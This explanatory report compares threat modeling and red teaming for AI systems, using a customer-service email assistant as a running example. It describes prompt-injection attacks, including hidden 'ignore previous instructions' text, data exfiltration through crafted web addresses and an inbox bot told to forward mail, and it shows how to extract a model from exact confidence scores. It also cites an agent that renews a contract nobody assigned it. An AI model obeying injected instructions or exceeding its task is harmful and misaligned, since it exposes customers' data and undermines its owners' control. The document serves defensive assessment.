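# What developers can answer and what needs red-team testing in AI security assessment

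## What are threat modeling and red teaming, and who proposed dividing the work between them?

Threat modeling and red teaming are two ways to assess a software system's security. In threat modeling, people who know the system, usually its builders, work out on paper what an attacker could do to it, what damage would follow and what to do about it. In red teaming, people or programs attack the system as an adversary would and report how far they got. Software companies used both methods before machine learning became common, and now apply them to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, to language models, which produce text, and to agents, which use a model to take actions such as sending a message.

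A threat-modeling session can take two hours and needs no finished product, while a red-team exercise needs a system to attack and people who know how to attack it. Anyone assessing a system therefore has to decide which questions to give the developers and which to give the red team. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper from Microsoft, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) suggested that developers address the impact of an attack, meaning the damage if it succeeds, and that red teams help assess its likelihood.

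To compare the two methods, suppose a company uses an assistant built on a language model to answer customers' questions by email. The assistant reads each message, looks up customer records in a database, writes a reply and sends it without an employee's approval. Anyone can write to the address, and the database holds every customer's details.

### Threat modeling in four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modeling as analyzing "representations of a system" to identify concerns about its security and privacy. These representations are drawings or descriptions, so the work can start before any code exists. Most practitioners organize it around four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Adam Shostack, a security consultant who led the design of a version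 of Microsoft's threat-modeling tool, traces the wording of the questions to several years of revision between 2006 and 2014.

The first question is "What are we working on?" In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2017) recommends answering it at a whiteboard with an architect, a tester and a security specialist, and letting the architects argue. The usual result is a data-flow diagram, a simplified picture of the system's main parts with arrows for the data moving between them. For the email assistant, the parts are the outside sender, the mailbox, the language model, the customer database and the service that sends mail. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises labeling each arrow with the data type and transfer protocol.

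The diagram also uses dashed lines to show trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. One boundary is between the public internet and the company's mailbox, since a message may come from a customer or a criminal. Another is between the language model and the database, because the model has just read a stranger's text and the database will act on whatever query the model sends. Microsoft recommends treating data that crosses a boundary as untrusted until it has been validated.

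The next question, "What can go wrong?", is the hard one. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), two Microsoft employees, supplied the best-known aid to answering it in *The threats to our products*, which sorted threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. They also distinguished three terms that people often confuse. A threat is something undesirable that could happen, such as a customer's record reaching a stranger. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, such as a database that answers every query from the assistant regardless of who wrote the email. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw, in this case writing the email.

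| STRIDE category | Meaning | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger poses as a customer and asks about that customer's order |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorization | An intruder edits the stored instructions that govern the assistant's replies |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A customer denies having sent a request, and no log settles the matter |
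| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | A reply contains another customer's home address |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A flood of messages keeps real customers from getting answers |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that the system's owner did not grant | An outsider's message leads the assistant to run searches reserved for staff |

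The team checks whether each category applies to each part of the diagram, including the arrows. It writes down every assumption that comes up ("we assume that logged-in users mean well") to check later. Microsoft considers STRIDE useful for beginners, who might otherwise miss a whole class of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

Machine learning makes threat modeling harder. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack wrote that he would not generally expect analysts using STRIDE to find perturbation attacks unless they had special training. In these attacks, an attacker makes small changes to an input to mislead a model. Shostack was reviewing new Microsoft guidance, which included a list of security questions specific to machine learning in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, by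 Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019).

To answer "What are we going to do about it?", a team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping a feature, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. The email assistant's builders might limit its lookups to the verified sender's record or require a person to approve every reply. In the organizations Shostack has worked with, 80 to 90 percent of the problems found this way were fairly straightforward to fix.

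The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram, whether the team had found threats and filed them as bugs, and whether anyone had fixed them. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time, and he suggests tracking over the years whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems. Answering the wider question takes evidence from outside the threat modeling exercise, because a team can fill in a STRIDE table with a mitigation for every row and still not know whether the mitigations work. Microsoft therefore tells teams to test them, and describes a threat model as the starting point for a security test plan.

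### What counts as red teaming

According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the term "red teaming" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was using a "red team" to play the Soviet Union against a blue team that played the United States. The term later spread to computer security, and from there to AI developers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organization. The group's stated objective is to improve security by "demonstrating the impacts of successful attacks" and by showing what works for the defenders.

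Penetration testing is closely related to red teaming. In one definition from NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors working under specific constraints try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. The standard method, which Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* reproduces from NIST's catalog of security controls, starts with an analysis based on full knowledge of the system. The testers use it to list potential vulnerabilities, then test which ones an attacker could exploit. Red-team exercises go further. According to the NIST text in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, they simulate attempts to compromise an organization's mission and business functions, by deceiving staff as well as attacking machines, and examine whether the organization can defend itself. For example, a penetration tester might check whether a forged sender address gets past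 the email assistant's identity check, while a red team might phone the support desk and talk an employee into changing the assistant's settings.

The computer-security literature that Feffer and colleagues review divides the work differently. It describes red teaming as modeling an adversary and mapping the space of vulnerabilities, and leaves the active search for them to penetration testers. Red teaming in that sense is quite close to threat modeling.

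A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule, which anyone can run on any model to get a comparable number. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI red team insists that the two differ, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that were already defined when it was built, whereas a red team can look for new ones. Red teams also attack whole products, including their databases and input filters, while many benchmarks test only the model. Automation has made the two harder to tell apart, because a program that sends a model thousands of stored attack prompts and reports the share that worked is doing something very like benchmarking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such semi-automated and automated methods are increasingly common.

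In AI, "red teaming" has come to mean much more than it originally did. Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises, on systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and surveyed the research literature. They found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Some teams were chosen experts with few limits on their time, while others were crowdworkers with limited time, who tended to return to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. The US executive order on AI that they quote defined red teaming broadly enough to include discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors," neither of which requires an attacker.

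Practitioners disagree along the same lines. In interviews reported by *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described red teaming as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk-management expert compared it to content moderation done in advance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, objected that equating red teaming with clever prompting shifts attention toward harmful content and away from attackers who might steal a model or the data it can access. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a concern that some red teaming is done for show. A company's statement that it has red-teamed a product is therefore not very informative unless the company also says who attacked what, with what access, and for how long. For security purposes, the useful definition of red teaming is the older, narrower one, an attack on the system of the kind a real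 adversary would mount.

### Attacks on systems that learn

Conventional attacks, such as stealing a password, work on AI systems as they do on any software, and machine learning makes others possible. The definitions below follow the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

- Evasion alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through.
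- Data poisoning tampers with training data to change what a model learns.
- A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, for instance a small square of white pixels in an image.
- Model theft, or model extraction, recovers a model's design or parameters, sometimes by sending it many queries and studying the answers.
- Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data, which is itself a disclosure if the data came from, say, the patients of one clinic.
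- Prompt injection places text in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

Prompt injection is the attack that matters most for the email assistant. Ordinary software handles a stranger's message as data, but a language model receives it in the same stream of text as its operator's instructions. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that the model can interpret any of that text as a command. Drawing a dashed line between the two on the engineers' diagram does not by itself separate them inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a scammer emails a user whose AI assistant summarizes mail. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. An attack on the customer-service assistant could do more harm, because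 that assistant can read the database and send mail on its own. An attacker could hide an instruction to look up somebody else's record and put the contents in the reply.

### The 2020 proposal

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations, 18 with more than 1,000 employees and 10 smaller, about how they were protecting machine-learning systems. At each, they questioned the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same employee. All the organizations had fairly mature machine-learning work and were familiar with the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of secure-engineering practices that Microsoft devised in the early 2000s. Security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care dominated the sample, which included no startups, and most of the organizations operated in the United States or Europe.

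Few of the 28 were ready for attacks on their models. Five reported a working knowledge of such attacks, and six were prepared to assign staff to the problem. They were also asked which attack would hurt them most, from a list that did not include prompt injection. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion.

The paper gives two versions of its best-known figure. According to the introduction, 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their systems. In the findings, the figure is 22 of 25, with three government bodies giving no satisfactory answer. The larger number may come from adding those three to the 22, but the paper does not explain it. The share is close to nine in ten either way. Two of the tables, on the organizations' sectors and on the most feared attack, also add up to 29 instead of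 28. The interviews give an adequate rough picture of industry around 2020, but the exact counts are not very reliable.

The division of work appears elsewhere in the paper, in one paragraph of a list of things missing when companies prepare a machine-learning system for release. The sentence that introduces it begins with the word "Informally." The authors write that the risk of an attack to an organization depends on its impact on the business and its likelihood. Threat modeling by the developers addresses the impact, and red teaming helps to assess the likelihood. They define red teaming as an independent security team exploiting the system "through any means possible." They give no formula for combining the two factors and report no test of whether developers judge impact well or red teams judge likelihood well. They also remark that suppliers of software to US governments must do red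 teaming, citing NIST's control on penetration testing, which lists red-team exercises as an enhancement.

The rule looks sensible for the email assistant. The developers know which records a lookup can return, so they can say what a stranger would learn if a lookup went wrong. It is hard to tell from a diagram whether a well-worded message can cause this, but a red team can try it. However, one of the machine-learning engineers in the interviews asked the researchers a question about impact that the engineer would be expected to answer under the proposed division: "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?"

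Microsoft's later practice does not follow this division either. Bullwinkel and colleagues, including Siva Kumar, advise red teams to start with an attack's possible real-world impacts and work backward to how an adversary could cause them. In one of their operations, testers used prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions, had the system write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data, so a single exercise showed both the damage and how an attacker could cause it. Microsoft has since advised against ranking AI risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. It tells teams to prioritize risks by impact and use likelihood to decide how to respond, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

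## Which security questions can developers answer from the design and records?

Developers can answer a security question from the design and records if a document, a setting, a contract or a log contains the answer. For example, they can answer "Who can contribute to the data sets you're training from?" by checking the storage system's list of accounts with write access. That question comes from a list of roughly fifty, counting sub-questions, that Marshall and colleagues published in November 2019, and no such record exists for many of the others.

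Microsoft wrote the list for design reviews, where security engineers and data scientists have to discuss attacks although few people have both sets of skills. The questions are grouped by subject into training data, ways the product could harm customers, and suppliers and outside users. That grouping works well for running a meeting, but to decide which answers to accept from developers, a reviewer also needs to know what would settle each question. The table shortens twelve of the questions and sorts them by what would settle them. The sorting is this report's, not Microsoft's.

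| Question | What would settle it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute to the training data? | A record | Write permissions on the data store, contracts with data suppliers |
| Does the model return raw confidence scores? | A record | The interface specification, or one response |
| Can you go back to an earlier version of the model? | A record | The archive of past models, the log of a practice restoration |
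| Can you promptly revoke a customer's access? | A record | Account settings, contract terms, logs of past revocations |
| Do you use models built by third parties? | A record | The software inventory, license agreements |
| What is the impact of someone copying the model? | The owner's judgment of loss | What a copy would let a rival or an attacker do |
| What is the impact of a false negative? | The owner's judgment of loss | What happens after the system misses something |
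| What is the impact of someone recovering the training data? | The owner's judgment of loss | Whose data it is, and what the company promised them |
| Can an outsider infer that a person was in the training data? | The trained model's behavior | Experiments on the model |
| Can the model output sensitive data? | The trained model's behavior | Experiments on the model |
| Is the training algorithm resilient to adversarial inputs? | The trained model's behavior | Experiments on the model |
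| What would it take to make the service deny access to legitimate users? | The trained model's behavior | Experiments on the model and the service around it |

### Questions that a record can settle

The question about confidence scores sounds like a detail, but the answer matters a great deal to someone trying to steal a model. Many classifiers return a probability with each answer. One of the simplest, logistic regression, multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Anyone can reverse the conversion:

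ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

An attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the exact probability gets one linear equation in *n* + 1 unknown numbers from each query, where *n* is the number of model inputs. After *n* + 1 well-chosen queries (21 for a model with twenty inputs), the attacker can solve for all the unknowns and so copy the model. Marshall and colleagues call this equation solving and recommend returning rounded values, because most legitimate users do not need several decimal places. Rounding makes each equation approximate, so the attacker needs more queries and gets a rougher copy.

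Developers can quickly check whether their service returns exact probabilities. Even if it returns only rounded scores, an attacker could copy the model by training an imitation on its answers.

Some records are useful only in combination. In one of the 2019 examples, a company collects oil futures data from a well-known website, and an intruder later breaks into the site and changes the figures. Even if the company has kept every earlier version of its model, the developers can pick one from before the tampering only if they know which training records came from that site and when. Another question on the list, about tracing a problem to its introduction into the data, covers this. A log of a practice restoration is also better evidence than a policy of keeping old versions, because it shows that somebody has loaded an old version and got it working.

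Records can answer only part of some questions. When asked how they would know if someone had tampered with their data, developers can point to a monitor that measures daily changes in the training set, which is a recommended defense. The configuration will confirm that the monitor exists and who receives its alerts, but someone has to test whether it would notice small changes by a careful attacker. A reviewer should split such questions in two before sending them to the developers, so that a "yes" to the first part isn't mistaken for an answer to both.

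### Questions about loss

Developers can't find the cost of a stolen model in the design or records, but Marshall and colleagues supply default severity ratings that a team can use as a starting point. They rate model theft "important" for security-sensitive models and "moderate" for others. They rate reconstructing private training data through queries "important", or "critical" if the data is sensitive or identifies people.

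The defaults depend on what the model is for. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages on it in private until one gets through, and the filter's owner will see none of the failed attempts. A copy of a film-recommendation model might mostly help a competitor. Engineers can explain both consequences, but estimating the losses takes someone who knows the business. The same is true of false negatives, the cases a detector should have flagged but didn't. A photo-tagging service loses very little by missing a cat, but a malware scanner that misses one file may let an intruder into a hospital's network.

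Developers can therefore say what an attacker would obtain or be able to do, but the product's owner, who may be a different person, has to say how bad that would be. The 2020 proposal to have developers address impact did not separate these two questions.

### Questions that only look answerable

Developers often can't tell from the design and records whether a model is vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Never releasing the training data doesn't rule out the attack, because models often respond a little differently to records they were trained on, and the attacker can look for that difference in the model's answers. The size of the difference depends on what the model retained from training, which the developers did not choose and may never have measured. There are exceptions; for example, some training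 methods put a provable limit on the difference.

Developers are in a similar position when asked about resilience to adversarial inputs. They have a record of the training method but not of the resulting model's weaknesses. For these questions, the most useful thing developers can supply is a report of an experiment, if somebody has run one.

### How the questions changed for language models and agents

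The 2019 document calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, and most of its questions suit a company that trains its own model and sells access to its predictions. None of the questions mentions prompts or tools. The builders of the email assistant may not have trained a model. If they rent a language model from a supplier, they have to pass the questions about training data to that supplier, and they face other choices that the 2019 questions weren't written for. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* still refers teams to the 2019 list for generative applications that handle sensitive data.

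Microsoft recommends in its 2026 guidance that teams begin with assets, the things they want to protect. These include databases, passwords, and the integrity of the model's instructions and actions. Teams should then decide what the system must never do. The email assistant's owner might rule that it must never show one customer another customer's record or promise a refund. These rules are again judgments about loss, but engineers can build them into the software.

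The next questions concern the system as it actually runs, which may differ from the one in the design documents. Microsoft wants teams to find out:

- how the system assembles prompts, memory and context
- which outside data it takes in, and how far the team trusts each source
- which tools it can call
- whether it acts only on request or also on its own
- where a human has to approve an action, and what enforces that

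Developers can answer nearly all of this by reading code. For the email assistant, the prompt might consist of the company's instructions, the stranger's message, the customer's record and a summary of earlier messages. For each piece, the developers should ask who could have written it. If the customer's record has a field for delivery notes that customers fill in, a customer can put instructions there, and the assistant will read them as part of the record. A diagram would probably still show the record as trusted, because it comes from the company's own database. A saved summary has the same problem, since an instruction that gets into it today will be in the prompt again next week. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary for this reason, and observes that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components.

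The phrase "human approval required" in a design document can describe two different arrangements. In one, the prompt tells the model to ask an employee before sending an email, but an attacker's instruction may override that. In the other, the mail server holds every draft until an employee releases it, and the model has no way to release one itself. Anyone who can read the server's configuration can tell which arrangement the company has.

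*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the source code of agent software, describes five boundaries, each with a yes/no check that the software should make whenever data crosses it. For example, the software should check whether text is "safe to place in trusted instructions" before adding it to the prompt, and whether a file operation stays within the permitted folder and size before carrying it out. An auditor can tell from the code whether each check exists and whether any route bypasses it.

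Some checks are more dependable than others. Comparing a file's location with a permitted folder is ordinary programming, and a reviewer can often verify it by reading the code. Deciding whether a paragraph of English is safe is much harder, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless ways. A reviewer can confirm from the code that a text filter is present, but can learn very little about what it catches.

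### Google's self-assessments

Google offers a form with questions of this kind, the *Risk Self Assessment*, that anyone can fill in. Adkins and Venables (2024) announced it in *SAIF Risk Assessment* as part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). The first of the form's thirteen questions is about how the organization uses generative models. The rest cover the handling of training and user data, inventories, access controls, protection against tampering, software dependencies, floods of queries, secure coding, adversarial testing, and whether the organization builds agents.

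The tool then immediately produces a report. It draws on fifteen risks, from data poisoning to "rogue actions" by agents, and separates those relevant to the organization from those it has mitigated. Each entry has a short explanation, suggested controls and the related questions. Five questions relate to data poisoning, and a company can look up most of the answers. The questions cover inventories, access, tampering, the ability to detect and undo changes, and whether the company checks its software and hardware components for security vulnerabilities.

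The form's only question about model evasion is whether the organization performs adversarial testing and training. The same question appears under prompt injection and three other risks. Developers can answer it from records, because test reports either exist or don't, but the risks concern how models behave under attack. The form has no place for what the tests found, so a company whose testers broke its model on every attempt could truthfully give the same answer as one whose testers never broke theirs.

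Vague wording also makes some questions unnecessarily hard to answer. Google asks whether an organization has "robust access controls" on its models and data, but two honest engineers could look at the same settings and disagree about whether they are robust. By contrast, someone else could check the answer to the 2019 question about who can contribute to the training data.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is shorter, with seven yes/no questions covering two risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. Its report lists seven measures as either in place or in need of consideration. Developers can answer several of the questions from configuration alone: whether the agent has its own identity with narrow credentials, whether it keeps a record of its actions, whether users can oversee critical actions, and whether rules restrict what its tools may do. They can also confirm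 that software screens incoming requests, but not how well it does so. They will often have to rely on the supplier's claims about the model's built-in resistance to prompt injection. The last question covers whether they have tested the agent against prompt injection, but again not what the tests found.

Google presents both forms as ways to start a conversation, and advises organizations to discuss the risk report with technical teams and audit their controls regularly. Used like that, the forms are a reasonable way to find missing controls, but they would be a poor basis for declaring a system secure.

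### Why permissions matter most for agents

Stealing data through an agent by prompt injection requires four things: the attacker's text must reach the model, the model must follow it, the agent must be able to read the data, and the software must let the data out. Only the second depends on the model's learned behavior. Developers can determine the other three from code and settings, and if they have fully blocked any one of those three, the theft fails even when the model does everything the attacker wants.

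OpenAI built a product setting on this reasoning. An assistant that browses the web can leak a secret without sending any message. The attacker uses text to instruct the assistant to open a web address containing the secret, then reads the request in the log of the server that receives it. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional mode that limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so that browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off some features, including agent mode and file downloads.

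OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes the risks that remain when the setting is on. Hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still reach the model and produce a wrong answer. Data can still leave through connected apps that an administrator has enabled, or through unforeseen combinations of features. OpenAI therefore advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. For example, an agent with no email tool could still copy a customer's address into a shared document that outsiders can open. Developers therefore have to list everything the agent can change that an outsider could observe, not just its tools for sending messages.

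Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Their examples of overly broad permissions are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both are easy to find by checking a list of permissions.

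The agencies' scenarios suggest two further questions. The first is whose rights the software checks. In one scenario, a company lets an agent install software patches and gives it broad access to files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks the employee's. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The email assistant has the same flaw if it looks up records for every sender through an account that can read the whole database.

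Developers also need to know when the software checks permissions. If it does so only at startup, an approval can outlast the conditions that justified it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent that relies on stored authorizations after an attacker has taken over one of its components, a third-party scheduling tool. The agent goes on calling sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check for every request. Developers could not detect this from a permission list alone. They would have to find where in the code the check happens.

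Developers can also learn something about impact from the answers about permissions, without predicting the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For the email assistant as built, that would be sending any customer's record to anyone who writes in. If an employee had to approve each reply, and the assistant had no other way to send data out, it would be an unsent draft. The best argument for letting developers judge impact is that they can work out this upper limit from the design, although they have to make the pessimistic assumption that the model will do whatever the attacker asks.

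However, developers cannot tell from an agent's permissions alone what it ought to do. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, so the payment would pass every technical check. But renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. Developers can use records to find out what an agent is able to do, but the owner has to decide which of those things it may do. Until someone writes that decision down, developers have nothing to compare the permissions with.

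### The Agents Rule of Two

The shortest useful questionnaire of this kind has three questions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and on a similar rule for Google's Chromium browser. Meta's questions, put as a developer would answer them, are these:

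- A: Can the agent process untrustworthy inputs?
- B: Can it access sensitive systems or private data?
- C: Can it change the state of anything, or communicate externally?

Meta's rule is that an agent may have at most two of these three properties within a session (a stretch of work that begins with a fresh context) until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

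Meta's main example is a bot that manages a user's inbox. A spam message tells the bot to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the bot has all three properties, and removing any one of them stops it. The bot could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. For a travel assistant that needs web pages and the user's private details, Meta would restrict the third property. A person confirms each booking, and the assistant opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it built itself, so that it can't leak private details through them.

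The customer-service assistant also has all three properties, so under the rule it should not send replies unsupervised. Some of Meta's remedies would not work here. The company cannot restrict incoming mail to trusted senders, because its customers are the public. Limiting replies to the person who wrote in would not help either, since that person may be the attacker. The remaining options are to have an employee approve replies or to have the database release only the verified sender's own record. The second option reduces what the assistant can reach but does not fully remove property B. It also depends on the identity check, because if a criminal can pose as a customer, the database will release that customer's record.

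Meta's original diagram of the rule labeled every pair of properties "safe." Within days, Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on his weblog, wrote that he liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk." Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes this simple rule depend heavily on what counts as "sensitive." The owner has to decide, for example, whether a company's public website counts, and the rule gives different results depending on the answer.

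"Trustworthy" raises a similar difficulty. Meta suggests close friends as an example of trusted senders, but a friend can forward an attacker's text without noticing it, or lose control of an email account. Developers can check the bot's settings to see which senders it accepts, but not whether everything those senders send is harmless.

Meta says the rule addresses the most serious consequences of prompt injection but not lesser ones, such as false information in an answer. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and Meta calls it a supplement to giving each agent only the access it needs. Meta adds that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta is still researching automated supervision for agents that run in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or pointless.

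The answers can also go out of date even if nobody changes the agent itself. OpenAI warns that a supplier's update may allow a read-only connector to write data. An agent that had properties A and B when the developers filled in the form would then have all three. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of every capability, with its owner and expected effect, and blocking new functions until the owner has reviewed them.

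## How complete and accurate are developers' answers?

Developers can get a security question wrong even when the answer is in their own records, and during threat modeling they also have to come up with the questions. Researchers have measured how well people do this, mostly in studies of students working on conventional software.

### How many threats do analysts find?

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science who applied STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. The students had a 50-page description of the system and had attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly get at most two hours of training. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analyzed a version of the system with no security controls.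 Each team drew a data-flow diagram, compared its parts with a catalog of known threats and wrote up those that applied. Two researchers marked the reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the entries.

They used two measures. Precision is the share of the listed threats that are correct, and recall is the share of the existing threats that the team found:

precision = correct threats listed / all threats listed

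recall = correct threats listed / (correct threats listed + threats overlooked)

If the email assistant faces 20 real threats and its builders list ten, eight of which are real, their precision is 80 percent and their recall is 40 percent.

The average student team listed 21 correct threats and five incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. On average, 81 percent of the threats a team listed were correct (precision), and the team found 36 percent of the existing threats (recall). The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, 16 more students added login and access controls to the system before analyzing it. Their precision and recall were slightly lower, at 76 and 31 percent, and they found only 0.5 correct threats per hour, perhaps because the system was more complex.

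Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Eight of the first ten teams found fewer than four in ten of the threats. The number of threats a team found was not correlated with the hours it worked, so a manager could not have used those hours to identify the good reports.

The researchers concluded that the students did not realize how much they had missed, based on conversations at the final exams and a questionnaire in which the students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more. The researchers saw no particular threat that everyone forgot. They had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the teams, since the catalog had 20 entries for denial of service alone.

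Developers trained like these students are probably right when they say that something can go wrong, so someone should look into it. But their list of problems is probably incomplete, however confident they are that it covers everything.

### Why recall is hard to measure

To calculate recall, researchers need a reference list of the threats that exist. Scandariato and colleagues took theirs from the same catalog the students used, keeping the entries that applied to the publishing system. Teams were therefore not penalized for missing a real threat that wasn't in the catalog. Reporting such a threat could even count against them, because the researchers accepted a threat as correct only if it matched a catalog entry. If the list had 60 threats and the true number was 80, a team that found 36 percent of the list and nothing else would have found 27 percent of the real threats.

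This matters more for new technology. The catalog was for conventional software, so a team analyzing the email assistant could find every relevant entry and still miss prompt injection. Nobody can fully solve the problem, because anyone with a complete list of a system's threats would not need threat modeling. As a result, threat analysis has no agreed "definition of done," and analysts spend time rechecking the material to reassure themselves that they have not missed anything important (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*).

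Recall also treats all threats as equal. Missing 39 trivial threats might do no harm, and the students did not have to rank theirs.

### Do experienced analysts do better?

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, did consider the priority of threats. They gave two teams from the automotive industry six hours to analyze a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. Six of the seven participants were experienced in this work, and the other was a trainee. Three participants used ordinary STRIDE, in which analysts list threats first and rank them afterward. The other four used a variant that starts from the most valuable assets and skips less important parts of the diagram.

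The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the other team 13. The researchers found none of them incorrect, but 15 of the 27 did not contain enough information to assess. One entry read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked," and the team had not discussed how anyone would hack it. Excluding these entries, the STRIDE team had 12 correct threats and the other team 13. The other team's list included eight high-priority threats, and the STRIDE team's only four. The STRIDE team had seen no possible attack where the other four were, and in one case wrote, "Repudiation is not a problem."

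The researchers did not measure recall, but the overlap between the two lists sets an upper limit on it. Only six correct threats appeared on both, so there were at least 19 to find, and neither team documented more than about two thirds of them. The second team left some out deliberately, as its method recommends, but that does not explain why the STRIDE team missed half of the known high-priority threats. Only one team used each method, so the study cannot show whether the method or the people caused the difference.

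Comparisons between methods have been inconclusive with larger groups too. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports on 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who analyzed a home monitoring system. Some checked each part of the diagram separately, and others checked each interaction between parts. In the original experiment, with 110 students, average precision was 62 percent for the part-by-part teams and 58 percent for the others. In the replication, it was 40 percent for part-by-part and 43 percent for interactions. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the two experiments give no good reason to prefer either variant on precision. Precision varied much more between pairs, from 0 to 87 percent. The replication did not measure recall.

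Precision was lower in the replication partly because the students had about two hours instead of four and worked in smaller teams. Stricter marking also lowered it. At least two pairs listed many threat categories without describing the attack, and the researchers marked all such entries as incorrect. They accepted seven of the 70 entries that one pair submitted. Tuma and colleagues instead excluded 15 vague entries from their count. Marking those as incorrect would have lowered the STRIDE team's precision from 100 percent to 44 percent, close to the students' results.

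Precision figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Reviewers can apply the stricter rule to developers' threat lists by asking how each attack would work. An entry with no answer may still point to a real problem, but nobody can yet judge its impact or decide how to test it.

### What do machine-learning practitioners know about attacks?

The analysts in these experiments were working on systems that did not use machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that few of the 28 organizations they studied were ready for attacks on their machine-learning models. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes some of the misunderstandings, based on interviews with 15 people at European startups. The interviewers asked each participant to draw one of their machine-learning projects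 and mark where someone could attack it. The participants did well on a test of machine learning but knew few of the attacks.

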